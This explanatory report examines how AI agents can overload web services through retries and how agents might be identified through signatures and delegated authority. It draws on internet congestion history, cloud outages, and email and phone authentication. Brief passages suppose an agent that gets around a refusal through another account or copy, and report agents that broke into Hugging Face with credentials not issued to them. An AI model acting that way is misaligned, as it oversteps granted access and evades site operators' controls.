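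A delay is easier to justify for a single unusually large order, much as a bank may hold an unusual payment. A fund that plans to own a stock for years usually loses little by waiting five minutes while a person checks a $2 million purchase. An agent that has to sell to repay a loan might not be able to wait that long.

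## How has the internet kept automated senders from overloading it?

When a network or server is overloaded, the internet mostly relies on senders to slow down voluntarily. This has worked well for moving data since the late 1980s, because operating systems slow down by default. It has worked less well for requests to servers, because each programmer decides what the software does after a failure, and many programs immediately resend the request.

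### The congestion collapse of 1986

Computers split data into packets, and routers pass the packets towards their destination. When packets arrive faster than a router can send them on, the router holds them in a queue, and once the queue is full it discards new arrivals. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets. If no acknowledgement comes within a certain time, the sender resends the packet.

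In October 1986, the speed of transfers between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced such collapses largely to how long senders waited before repeating a packet. The TCP standard suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time, which was long enough only while the network ran below about 30% of its capacity. On a busier network, many packets took much longer than average, so senders repeated packets that were merely late. The copies lengthened the queues and made more packets late. If each late packet makes more than one other packet late, the branching ratio is above one.

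Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels rewrote TCP for Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. The new version measured how much the round-trip time varied as well as its average, so it rarely repeated a packet too early. If it had to repeat the same packet several times, it waited exponentially longer before each attempt (exponential backoff). It also began each connection with a single packet and doubled the number in transit every round trip, instead of sending a full load at once. On one test link, the old software used only 35% of the available capacity and sent some of the data five times. With the slower start, the new software did not have to repeat anything.

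### How two senders come to share a link

The best-known part of the remedy adjusts the window, the number of packets a sender may have in transit at once. The sender halves its window if a packet goes missing and otherwise adds one packet per round trip. Transmission faults were rare on most links, so a missing packet almost always meant a full queue, and the network did not need to send a special warning.

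Suppose a link can carry 22 packets per round trip. Sender A has a window of 20 and sender B has a window of 4, so the link is overloaded and both lose packets.

| Moment | A's window | B's window | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overload | 20 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| Both halve | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Six round trips later, overload | 16 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Both halve | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Six round trips later, overload | 14 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
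| Both halve | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Six round trips later, overload | 13 | 11 | 24 | 2 |

Adding one packet to each window leaves the gap unchanged, while halving both windows halves the gap. The two senders therefore approach equal shares without exchanging messages or knowing how large the link is. Engineers call this rule additive increase, multiplicative decrease. If the senders subtracted the same number of packets after an overload instead of halving, A would keep its lead of 16. If they increased their windows by a percentage instead of one packet, the windows would soon grow too fast for the queue to empty between overloads.

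For simplicity, the table assumes that both senders have the same round-trip time and that both lose packets at every overload. In Jacobson's full version, a sender also cuts its window to one packet after a loss, quickly raises it to half its old size, and only then begins adding one packet at a time.

Jacobson tested the rule by starting four large file transfers over one slow link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted, and one transfer got a twelfth of its fair share. With it, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link, though two of them still ran nearly twice as fast as the others. The test was small, and Jacobson chose conditions that would cause congestion. But because the two runs used the same link and differed mainly in the software, they are better evidence of the rule's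 effect than a comparison of the internet before and after the change.

### Why the rule spread without enforcement

No authority checked whether senders obeyed. The new code came with the operating system, so most programmers used it without knowing about it. Much of it also helped whoever installed it, even if every other sender kept the old software. Connections ran faster when they didn't resend data needlessly, and the slower start alone raised one test connection's average speed over a minute from 7 to about 19 kilobytes a second.

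When a sender halves its window, it also benefits other senders. A program that refused to halve its window could take more than its share while the others slowed down. Jacobson recognised that software at the ends of a connection could not guarantee fair shares, and thought routers would have to help. A router could protect other senders by dropping most of the packets from one that ignored its signals to slow down.

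Even so, the rule is still in use, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history by ESnet, the US energy department's research network. AI agents follow it automatically too, because even an agent that writes its own program to fetch web pages normally lets the operating system handle the packets.

But TCP divides a link's capacity among connections, not people, so an agent that opens nine connections can take about 90% of a link it shares with a person who opens one. TCP also doesn't account for how much work a request creates for the server. A request of a few hundred bytes barely affects the network, yet it may start a database search that occupies a server for seconds.

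### Retry storms

Programs repeat failed requests because many failures are brief. If a server fails one request in a hundred at random, retrying usually works and adds only about 1% to the load. When overload causes the failures, retries add to the overload, which engineers call a retry storm.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, describes how retries can overload a server. In its example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. The senders retry those 100 a second later, when 10,100 new requests arrive, so the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. A second after that, it receives 10,300 and rejects 300. The excess keeps growing, and the server may eventually crash and pass its load to other servers.

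Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose a shopping agent requests a price from a shop's website, the website queries a stock service, and the stock service queries a database. The agent, website and stock service each make up to four attempts per request. If the database has failed, the agent's search for one price can therefore send it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. A thousand agents each looking up one price would generate 64,000.

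The full 64 requests reach the database only if every attempt fails. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability p. A second attempt is then necessary with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so the average number of attempts with a maximum of m is

1 + p + p² + … + p^(m−1) = (1 − p^m)/(1 − p).

This is the earlier formula for a cascade, with p as the branching ratio and a cap on the number of rounds.

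| Attempts that fail | Average load, one layer retries (up to 4) | Average load, three layers retry (up to 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

When half of the attempts fail, three layers of retries send hardly more requests than one layer and make the agent almost certain to retrieve its price. That helps explain why the design passes testing. Layered retries become dangerous only when nearly all attempts fail, and during an overload each extra request raises the failure rate further.

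The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a similar case in which three tries at each of five layers multiply the load on a database by 243. It generally recommends retrying at only one layer, although retrying at the top repeats work that the lower layers have already done. An AI agent can add a layer that the system's designers did not count. Its software library may try four times and report an error, and the language model may then call the same tool again. If the model makes four such calls, the 64 requests become 256.

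### Overloads that outlast their cause

A retry storm can continue after the original fault has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, clients repeat them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but retries keep the load at 1,400, so requests continue to fail even though the server could handle the original 700.

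A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its cause has gone. To end it, someone usually has to cut the load far below the level that was safe before. Google's guide gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not help, because too few servers are still working to handle it. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load may have to fall to about 1,000.

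Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) drew on a decade of running very large systems to give these failures a common description in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. They found that such failures had caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies, sometimes without any broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs. The underlying cause was often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable, such as retries. They left open how to build systems that resist metastable failures nobody has seen yet.

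Most of the examples in that paper came from Facebook, so Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports from many organisations. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included four of the 15 major outages that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had in about a decade. Companies choose which incidents to publish and how much detail to give, so these counts show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing mathematics and simulations to find the conditions for such a failure in advance, but demonstrates the approach only on a simple example.

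### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A system called Service Control checks permissions and quotas for every request to Google's cloud services. On 12 June 2025, a policy change with blank fields reached this system and spread worldwide within seconds. The blank fields triggered a bug that crashed Service Control in every region. According to Google's incident report, which the ticketing company Ventrata reproduced for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the faulty code within 40.

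Smaller regions then recovered. In the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing times between attempts. Engineers limited how many copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover.

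Random waits would not have prevented this outage, because the first crash was a common shock, but they might have shortened it. According to a short report by Google (2025), all regions but one had recovered by 12:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the incident ended at 1:49 p.m. The restart problem therefore probably added about an hour in that region, or somewhat less if a region that large would have recovered late anyway.

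The quota checks that failed are a form of rate limiting. Google plans to let requests through when a check breaks, which keeps services running but removes the limit when a flood of repeated requests is likely. It also promised to introduce such policy data gradually and ensure its systems use backoff with random waits.

### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Four months later, AWS had a longer failure in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces it to two automatic programs that updated the same internet address record. Because of unlucky timing, one program deleted the record the other had just put in place. Other systems could then no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on. The fault began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, and engineers had restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

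Customers still couldn't start new virtual servers. A system that manages the physical machines must renew a temporary lease on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", the term engineers used for what happened to the network in 1986.

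An overloaded system can stay busy while getting little done. Suppose it can process 100 renewals a second, and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. A queue of 5,000 takes 50 seconds, so every renewal succeeds. A queue of 60,000 takes ten minutes, so nearly all the attempts expire before the system reaches them. If it admitted only 5,000 at a time, it could finish all 60,000 in the same ten minutes.

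Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart the managing system's computers, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every lease was in place. This part of the failure lasted three hours after its cause was gone. Limiting the work appears to have been decisive, but the engineers combined it with the restarts, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

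Automatic health checks, a safety feature, caused further trouble that morning. They tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so servers alternately failed and passed. The system withdrew capacity in response, some of it healthy, until engineers turned off the automatic withdrawal at 9:36 a.m. AWS said it would limit how much capacity the checks can remove and would set its rate limits according to queue length.

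Later outages have had similar features. When one of Google's London data centres lost power on 20 October 2026, automatic systems moved its work to the other two zones in the region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the sudden demand used up their available capacity and caused errors outside the zone that had lost power. Engineers later let traffic back into the recovered zone gradually.

### Backoff, random waits and retry budgets

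Clients that fail together can keep retrying together if they use only exponential backoff. Suppose 1,000 agents fail at the same moment, and the server can then accept 100 at a time. If they all wait one second, then two, then four, and keep doubling the wait, the server accepts 100 agents at each attempt and the last group succeeds on the tenth, about 17 minutes later. If each agent instead retries at a random moment in the next 20 seconds, about 50 arrive each second and the server can accept them all as they come.

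This randomness is called jitter. *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes how to add it to the waiting rule. According to a later update to the article, most of AWS's software development kits now support it. The default setting described in AWS's *Retry behavior* combines backoff and jitter with a limit on retries.

The limit on retries is necessary because waiting only postpones them. Most programs cap the wait to keep it from growing to hours, so during a long outage all the clients end up retrying steadily at the maximum interval. A retry budget limits these retries. Google suggests, for example, allowing a program 60 retries a minute, after which it reports failures without trying again. A program that sends 6,000 requests a minute and retries each up to three times would send 24,000 during a complete failure. With the budget, it would send 6,060.

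AWS uses tokens to limit retries. Each retry uses up tokens and successful requests restore them, so clients can retry freely when most requests succeed but only rarely when most fail. The Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because they use more of the server's time to improve one client's chances.

These budgets work best when one program sends many requests. If a thousand AI agents run separately, each with a budget of 60 retries a minute, they can still send 60,000 retries a minute together. A company that hosts many agents could make them share one budget, but this would not limit agents that run elsewhere.

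A client cut-off, which programmers usually call a circuit breaker, stops a client from sending requests to a server for a while when too many have failed. The client then tries a few requests to see whether the server has recovered. This relieves the server more than a retry budget does, because it stops first attempts as well as retries. The Builders' Library warns that cut-offs are hard to test, because the system behaves differently once they act, and that they can make recovery much slower. AWS therefore prefers to limit retries with tokens. Cut-offs also need random timing, because many clients could otherwise resume together and send a new burst of requests.

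### What the server can do

A server cannot make clients wait, but it can refuse their requests before doing much work on them, which engineers call load shedding. Google's guide recommends this when too many requests are already in progress, because refusing a request quickly uses far less memory and processing time than working on one that eventually fails. It also suggests answering the newest requests first, since a person who has waited ten seconds for a search has probably reloaded the page.

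Which requests a service refuses also matters. During the October outage, AWS held back background tasks so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* suggests sending all the errors to the same group of clients, so that the others get normal service. If 30% of requests failed at random instead, only about 3% of tasks that need ten successful requests would finish without a retry.

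A web server that refuses a request can give the reason in its HTTP status code, and 429 means "Too Many Requests". The server can add a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to try again. The client does not have to obey it. If a server sends a thousand clients the same 60-second wait at once, it may get a thousand requests a minute later, so the server should vary the wait or clients should add a random delay (jitter).

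The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been drafting headers that would warn clients before they reach a limit. The headers would state how many requests a client may send in a given period, how many it has left, and when the count restarts. An agent with 100 requests left and 50 seconds to go could send two a second instead of sending all 100 at once and being refused for the rest of the period. Many websites already publish these numbers in their own formats, and a common format would let general-purpose software read them, though clients would still decide whether to slow down.

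### A penalty that cut off healthy routes

Rules that penalise repeated disturbances can also do harm. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, whose routers send neighbouring networks lists of the addresses they can reach. If a connection keeps failing and recovering, each change can make routers around the world recalculate their routes. In 1998 the IETF published a remedy called route flap damping, in which a router temporarily stops using a route that changes too often.

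Under a common default setting, each withdrawal of a route adds 1,000 penalty points, and the penalty halves every 15 minutes. A router stops using the route when the penalty passes 2,000 and uses it again when the penalty falls below 750. Three withdrawals in quick succession bring the penalty to nearly 3,000, and the route stays out of use for about 30 minutes, the time the penalty takes to halve twice.

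The designers of damping meant it to spare routes that rarely failed. In 2002 Mao and colleagues showed, with a mathematical model and simulations, that it could block a route for up to an hour after a single failure and recovery. When a route disappears, routers try longer and longer alternatives before they give up, and they announce each one to their neighbours. A distant router can therefore receive a series of changes from one failure and count each as new instability. The problem could be worse in well-connected networks because they had more alternative paths.

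In 2006 RIPE, a forum of mainly European network operators, advised its members not to use damping. Later measurements by Pelsser and colleagues suggested that damping could work with a much higher threshold. About 3% of the address blocks they observed produced 36% of the update messages, so damping only those blocks could remove many unnecessary updates. In 2014 the IETF recommended raising the threshold from 2,000 to at least 6,000, which would spare most routes that had failed only once.

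Many operators never changed their settings. In 2020 Gray and colleagues sent test routes across the internet and estimated that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, mostly with the old defaults. Defaults had helped Jacobson's rule spread, but they also kept a bad damping setting in use for years after researchers had explained what was wrong with it.

An automatic penalty for AI agents could make the same mistake. In the shopping example, one request for a price turned into 64 requests at the database because several layers repeated it. If the database penalised whoever sent the most requests, it would block the stock service, which would cut off every customer of the shop. A safer rule would treat all 64 as copies of one original request, but each layer would have to pass along a label identifying that request.

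### Will AI agents slow down when asked?

There appears to be no published measurement of how often AI agents wait after a 429 response, obey Retry-After or add jitter, and there is no good public data on how much of the strain on web services comes from agents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, because they read many rarely visited pages that its servers near users had not stored. The report shows that automated traffic can put much more load on servers than its volume suggests, but most of these bots were probably crawlers, so it does not show how agents behave.

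Whether an agent limits its retries probably depends largely on which software it uses. An agent that calls AWS through AWS's own software development kit gets backoff, jitter and a retry limit by default. If the agent writes its own short program to fetch data, the program may have none of these. Even experts leave them out. Google found backoff missing from one of its central systems, and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) tells engineers never to assume that a library has it. In the revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) observed that the "obvious" way to write TCP could do exactly the wrong thing in a congested network.

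Language models have some advantages over older software. They were trained on many examples of programs with backoff, and they can understand a written request to come back later even if no programmer planned for it. An agent that decides on each retry itself is also slower than a simple loop, because a model often takes seconds to choose its next step. But the agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to its goal and look for another way in, such as a different account or a second copy of the same service.

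A small minority of agents could overload a server by retrying too often. Suppose 1,000 agents use a server that can handle 100 requests a second. After a brief failure, 950 of them back off, but the other 50 each retry ten times a second. Those 50 send 500 requests a second, five times what the server can handle, so it stays overloaded however long the others wait.

If the server accepted at most one request a second from each agent, the 50 agents could use only half of its capacity. It would have to reject their other 450 requests without using up the resources it needs to keep working. It would also have to detect when several addresses or accounts belong to the same agent.

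## Can agents be made to identify themselves, and would it reduce harm?

A website can recognise an agent reliably if the agent's operator signs its requests, and several large AI companies now sign some of theirs. The site can then apply one limit to an operator whose requests come from many addresses. It cannot tell from a signature whom the agent is working for or whether the request is harmful, and an operator that doesn't want to be recognised can send unsigned requests.

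### Why the old identifiers stopped working

Web clients usually send a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program. Any program can copy another's string, sometimes for a good reason. An agent that controls Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome, may need to name Chromium so that pages display properly. Amazon's terms require agents to declare themselves in a similar line of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking visitors to state their names at an unmonitored door.

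An internet address is harder to fake on the web, because the client must receive the server's replies to complete a connection. But many agents run on addresses that cloud companies rent to one customer after another. A site that trusts an address because a known crawler used it last month may admit a different customer today. Agents that run on a person's own computer share that person's home internet address.

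An agent could instead agree on a password with each site, but a thousand agents and a million sites would need a billion passwords. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes signatures that need no prior agreement between agent and site. This protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, is the main candidate for a common standard.

### One signed request

An agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests, and it publishes the public key so that anyone can check the signatures. Suppose a shopping agent requests a page from a coffee shop's website at noon. The signature on the request covers the information in this table.

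| Signed information | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The coffee shop's domain name | Stops anyone from reusing the signature at another site |
| Signature-Agent | The operator's domain name | Shows where to find the public key |
| Created and expires | 12:00 and 12:01 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Key ID | A fingerprint of the public key | Shows which of the operator's keys to use |
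| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Shows what the signature is for |

The shop's server reads the operator's domain name and downloads a list of public keys from a fixed location on that domain. It picks the key that matches the key ID and checks the signature. It stores the list so it can check later requests without another download. A valid signature shows that somebody with one of the domain's private keys signed the request. The shop can then count all such requests together, whatever IP addresses they come from.

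The shop's server must store each key with the domain that published it. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the server to store it, and then sign a request that names a well-known company's domain. The server would find a matching key and wrongly attribute the request to that company.

If the server cannot download the list, the draft treats the request as unverified, rather than as having an invalid signature, and lets the site decide what to do. It also tells sites to keep any keys they have already stored, so that a failure at one operator does not immediately cut off its agents everywhere. Sites should retry the download with backoff and jitter, for the same reasons as other retries.

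The minimum signature covers the site but not the page, the type of request or its contents. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. Operators can also sign the page address and a fingerprint of the contents. A shop that takes orders from agents would be wise to require both, because the quantity and delivery address are usually in the contents.

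A stolen private key is a more serious problem, because the thief can keep making new signatures. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from its published list and wait for each site's stored copy to expire. Until then, the site will keep accepting the key. Stored copies last a day in the draft's example, and a thief sending ten requests a second could send one site 864,000 requests in the operator's name in that time.

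An IETF working group adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026. The group is now responsible for the text, which is still a draft and can change. The June version, for example, only recommended naming the operator's domain, but the September version requires it. Companies started work before there was a standard. Cloudflare published the idea in May 2025 and began using signatures to verify bots that July.

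### What a valid signature leaves out

Suppose the coffee shop receives a signed order for 400 bags from a well-known assistant company. The shop can't tell which customer the agent is working for, whether that customer asked for 400 bags or 4, or whether the order is part of a fraud. Meunier and Major acknowledge in their draft that a valid signature does not establish that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request.

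The draft's scheme does not establish who the operator is. Anyone can register a new domain for about $10 a year and publish keys there, so an operator with a hundred domains could get a hundred times the permitted rate. The draft does not try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. A site could limit the benefit of extra domains by making all unfamiliar domains share one small allowance, but new, honest operators would have to share it too.

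A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would give sites more information through a card on which an operator publishes its identity, its purpose and the request rate to expect. If an agent's card listed one request a second and the agent sent fifty, the site would have reason to suspect a fault. Because the operator writes the card itself, the card is more useful for detecting accidents than deliberate deception.

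Signatures also don't show whether agents run on the same language model. Two companies that use the same model sign with different domains, so a site could not tell that thousands of apparently unrelated agents have the same weakness.

### How delegation would add the missing information

Delegation means that a principal gives an agent limited authority in a form that can be checked. Most current proposals extend OAuth, the system that lets an app read someone's calendar without their password. The user approves the access, and a server issues the app a token, a digital record of what the app may do and until when.

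Suppose Alice lets an assistant spend $50 on coffee, and the assistant passes part of the task to a second agent.

| Grant | Spending limit | Where | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to the assistant | $50 | Any coffee shop | Midnight |
| The assistant to the buying agent | $30 | One shop | 1 p.m. |

The shop would check that Alice's grant is genuine and that the assistant passed on no more authority than it had. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft about agents that work across organisations, notes that today's tokens usually can't prove the second point to an outsider. When they can't, the shop has to trust the company that issued the token.

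Such a check alone would not enforce Alice's limit. If the assistant gave two buying agents $30 each, both grants would be narrower than hers, yet together the agents could spend $60. Somebody would have to keep a running total of what the agents spend, as a broker does to enforce a trading firm's credit limit.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan points out that proving an agent's authority does not necessarily require identifying the person who granted it, so a shop may not need Alice's name to deal with her agent.

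#### Which copy of the agent acted

At that meeting, IETF 127, the OAuth group and a group that works on identity for software held a joint session, where they discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it. *Client instances are actors not new clients* gives an example in which a planning agent, hosted by an outside supplier, leaks a company's customer records while using a valid token and valid authority from Alice. The company can see that the planning agent acted for Alice, but not which copy leaked the records, so it can't tell whether to stop one copy or all of them.

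*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes tokens that identify each copy of an agent, any further agents it creates, and the model it runs on. If exchanges required and stored the model's identity, regulators would have records linking orders to models, which they now lack.

IETF 127 also included a session on audit records, called AUDIT, which the IETF had declined a request for in July. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that these records link what the user intended, what authority the agent received and what it did. The records would not prevent an accident, but an investigator could use them afterward to find the step at which an order for 4 bags became an order for 400.

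#### How far the standards have got

None of this is close to a finished standard. In June 2026, the OAuth group's minutes listed seven drafts on delegation alone and included the question of whether it was too early to combine them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the group's discussion of a proposal does not mean it has accepted it. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no existing standard can cancel a whole chain of grants within a second, so if Alice changed her mind, the buying agent's token might keep working until 1 p.m.

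The US standards agency NIST is also working on agent identity. It published a paper on the subject in February 2026 and received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In October it set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A separate system, not the agent, should decide what the agent may do. NIST says current standards do not yet meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

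NIST has also found that people give agents their personal passwords. The agent's activity then looks like the customer's to the site, so neither signatures nor grants can help. Asking people to approve each grant is a weak safeguard, as the Citigroup trader's 711 warnings showed.

A World Bank specialist rated how well governments' existing systems could handle delegation to AI agents (*Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, from Biometric Update). The specialist rated them "strong" at confirming who approved an action and "partial" at establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. The ability to confirm that a particular action is within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

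Some proposals link agents to users without a full grant. Trusted Agent Delegation, from Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity, includes a scrambled code for each user, so a site can block one account instead of everyone who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

Even a perfect grant of authority would not show whether an action is harmful. In the earlier example of 2,000 agents selling on a false news story, every order could have had proper authority. People or agents can also obtain credentials that were not issued to them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

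### Source addresses: the benefit goes to others

Internet engineers have tried before to make senders identify themselves. Every packet carries a source address, and a network can check that packets leaving it carry addresses that belong there. Without this check, an attacker can send a server a small request that carries a victim's address, and the server will send a much larger reply to the victim. Attackers did this to the software site GitHub in February 2018, using servers whose replies could be about 51,000 times as large as the request. The flood reached 1.35 terabits per second.

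The IETF recommended the check, called source address validation, as best practice in 2000. In 2019, Luckie and colleagues reported that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the previous year still let out packets with false source addresses. Volunteers ran the tests, so the sample was not random.

A network that checks outgoing packets for forged source addresses pays for the work and risks blocking its own customers by mistake, while other networks get the benefit. This is probably the main reason for the slow progress, but not the only one, since at least two thirds of the tested networks also accepted incoming packets with forged internal addresses, even though blocking them would have protected the networks themselves.

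Partial coverage achieves little, because an attacker can use any network that doesn't check. The victim also can't demand better identification, since a reply from an abused server looks the same whoever sent the request.

### Email: large receivers set the terms

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email, and three methods help receivers detect this. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature that receivers check against a public key, much like Web Bot Auth. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible sender address, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

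DMARC spread slowly for years. Durumeric and colleagues found in 2015 that only 1.1% of popular domains with mail servers had a DMARC policy. Yet Gmail could authenticate 94% of the messages it received by SPF or DKIM, because the largest senders used these protocols.

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three methods from bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Bulk senders also had to make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages.

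| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Popular domains with a valid DMARC record (EasyDMARC) | 27% in 2023 | 48% in 2025 |
| Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users (Google) | | Down 65%, or 265 billion fewer in 2024 |
| Reported losses from business email fraud (FBI) | $2.9 billion in 2023 | $2.8 billion in 2024 |

The first two rows are before-and-after comparisons by companies with an interest in the result. EasyDMARC, for example, sells DMARC services. Microsoft introduced similar rules in 2025, which may explain part of the later increase. Still, it is hard to think of another cause for such a large change so quickly. Senders that had ignored the advice for years followed it once two large receivers might refuse their mail.

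The fraud figures barely changed. Fraudsters can pass every check by writing from a hacked account or registering a domain that resembles a real one. In a 2023 report on phishing, Cloudflare found that 89% of unwanted messages had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. If 95% of wanted messages also pass, passing makes the odds that a message is wanted only about 7% higher (0.95 / 0.89 ≈ 1.07).

Authentication is more useful when receivers combine it with a record of past behaviour. The complaint limit works because Google can attribute each complaint to a domain that the sender can't easily disown. A fraudster can switch to a new domain, but a company with an established name has a strong reason to fix whatever is causing the complaints.

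### Phone calls: valid signatures on unwanted calls

The US required large phone companies to sign caller ID information by the end of June 2021, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company signs each call at one of three levels. Level A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number shown. Level B means it knows only the customer, and level C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

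YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion automated calls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period, but better blocking and legal action against the largest callers could account for much of that fall.

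Many calls lose their signatures on the way because older telephone equipment can't carry them. In 2023 and 2024, samples from TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, suggested that only about 40% of calls were still signed when they reached the receiving company. A phone company that blocked every call that arrived unsigned would block many wanted calls.

TransNexus has also repeatedly found automated nuisance calls with valid signatures, some of them at level A. In January 2024, nearly 4,000 calls used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary election. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at level A, although the number shown belonged to someone who had nothing to do with them. It later paid $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Caller ID signing gives phone companies a conflict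 of interest, because the company that vouches for a caller also earns money from the call.

Signatures can help investigators trace bad calls, but cutting off the companies that carry them seems to have worked better. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying traffic from a group that had made billions of calls about car warranties, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 providers from a database of approved companies, so other companies must refuse their calls.

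### What separated success from failure

| | Source addresses | Email | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sender would comply | Mostly to help others | To get mail delivered | The law requires it |
| Can receivers refuse unidentified traffic? | No | Yes, from bulk senders | Rarely |
| Coverage | At most three quarters of tested networks | 94% of mail reaching Gmail, in 2015 | About 40% of calls on arrival |
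| Consequence for identified abuse | Few | Receivers filter or reject the domain's mail | Regulators act case by case |

Google could refuse unauthenticated mail without losing much that people wanted, because nearly all the mail reaching Gmail was already authenticated. On the web, however, people make most requests and their browsers don't sign them, so a site that refused every unsigned request would turn away most of its visitors along with the agents.

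Sites could copy Google's threshold instead and require signatures only from clients that send many requests. That would cover crawlers and runaway agents, which cause most overloads, but it would miss an agent that buys one item at a time through an ordinary browser. To cover that kind of agent, a site would have to require a signature or a grant for certain actions, such as placing an order, and give people another way to show that they are not agents.

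Cloudflare is the nearest equivalent to Gmail, since it checks signatures for the many sites it serves. Its directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. But each site decides how to treat unsigned traffic, and sites disagree about whether they want agents.

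### Which agents sign their requests

By late 2026 several large companies were signing, though often only part of their traffic.

| Agent or service | Signing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Signs its requests |
| Bedrock AgentCore (Amazon) | Signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service; plans keys for each customer |
| Google-Agent | Signs some requests, as an experiment |
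| Muse (Meta) | Has signed a few requests since about 12 October |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Signs when it runs in the cloud, but not on a customer's own computer |
| Instinct | Does not sign |

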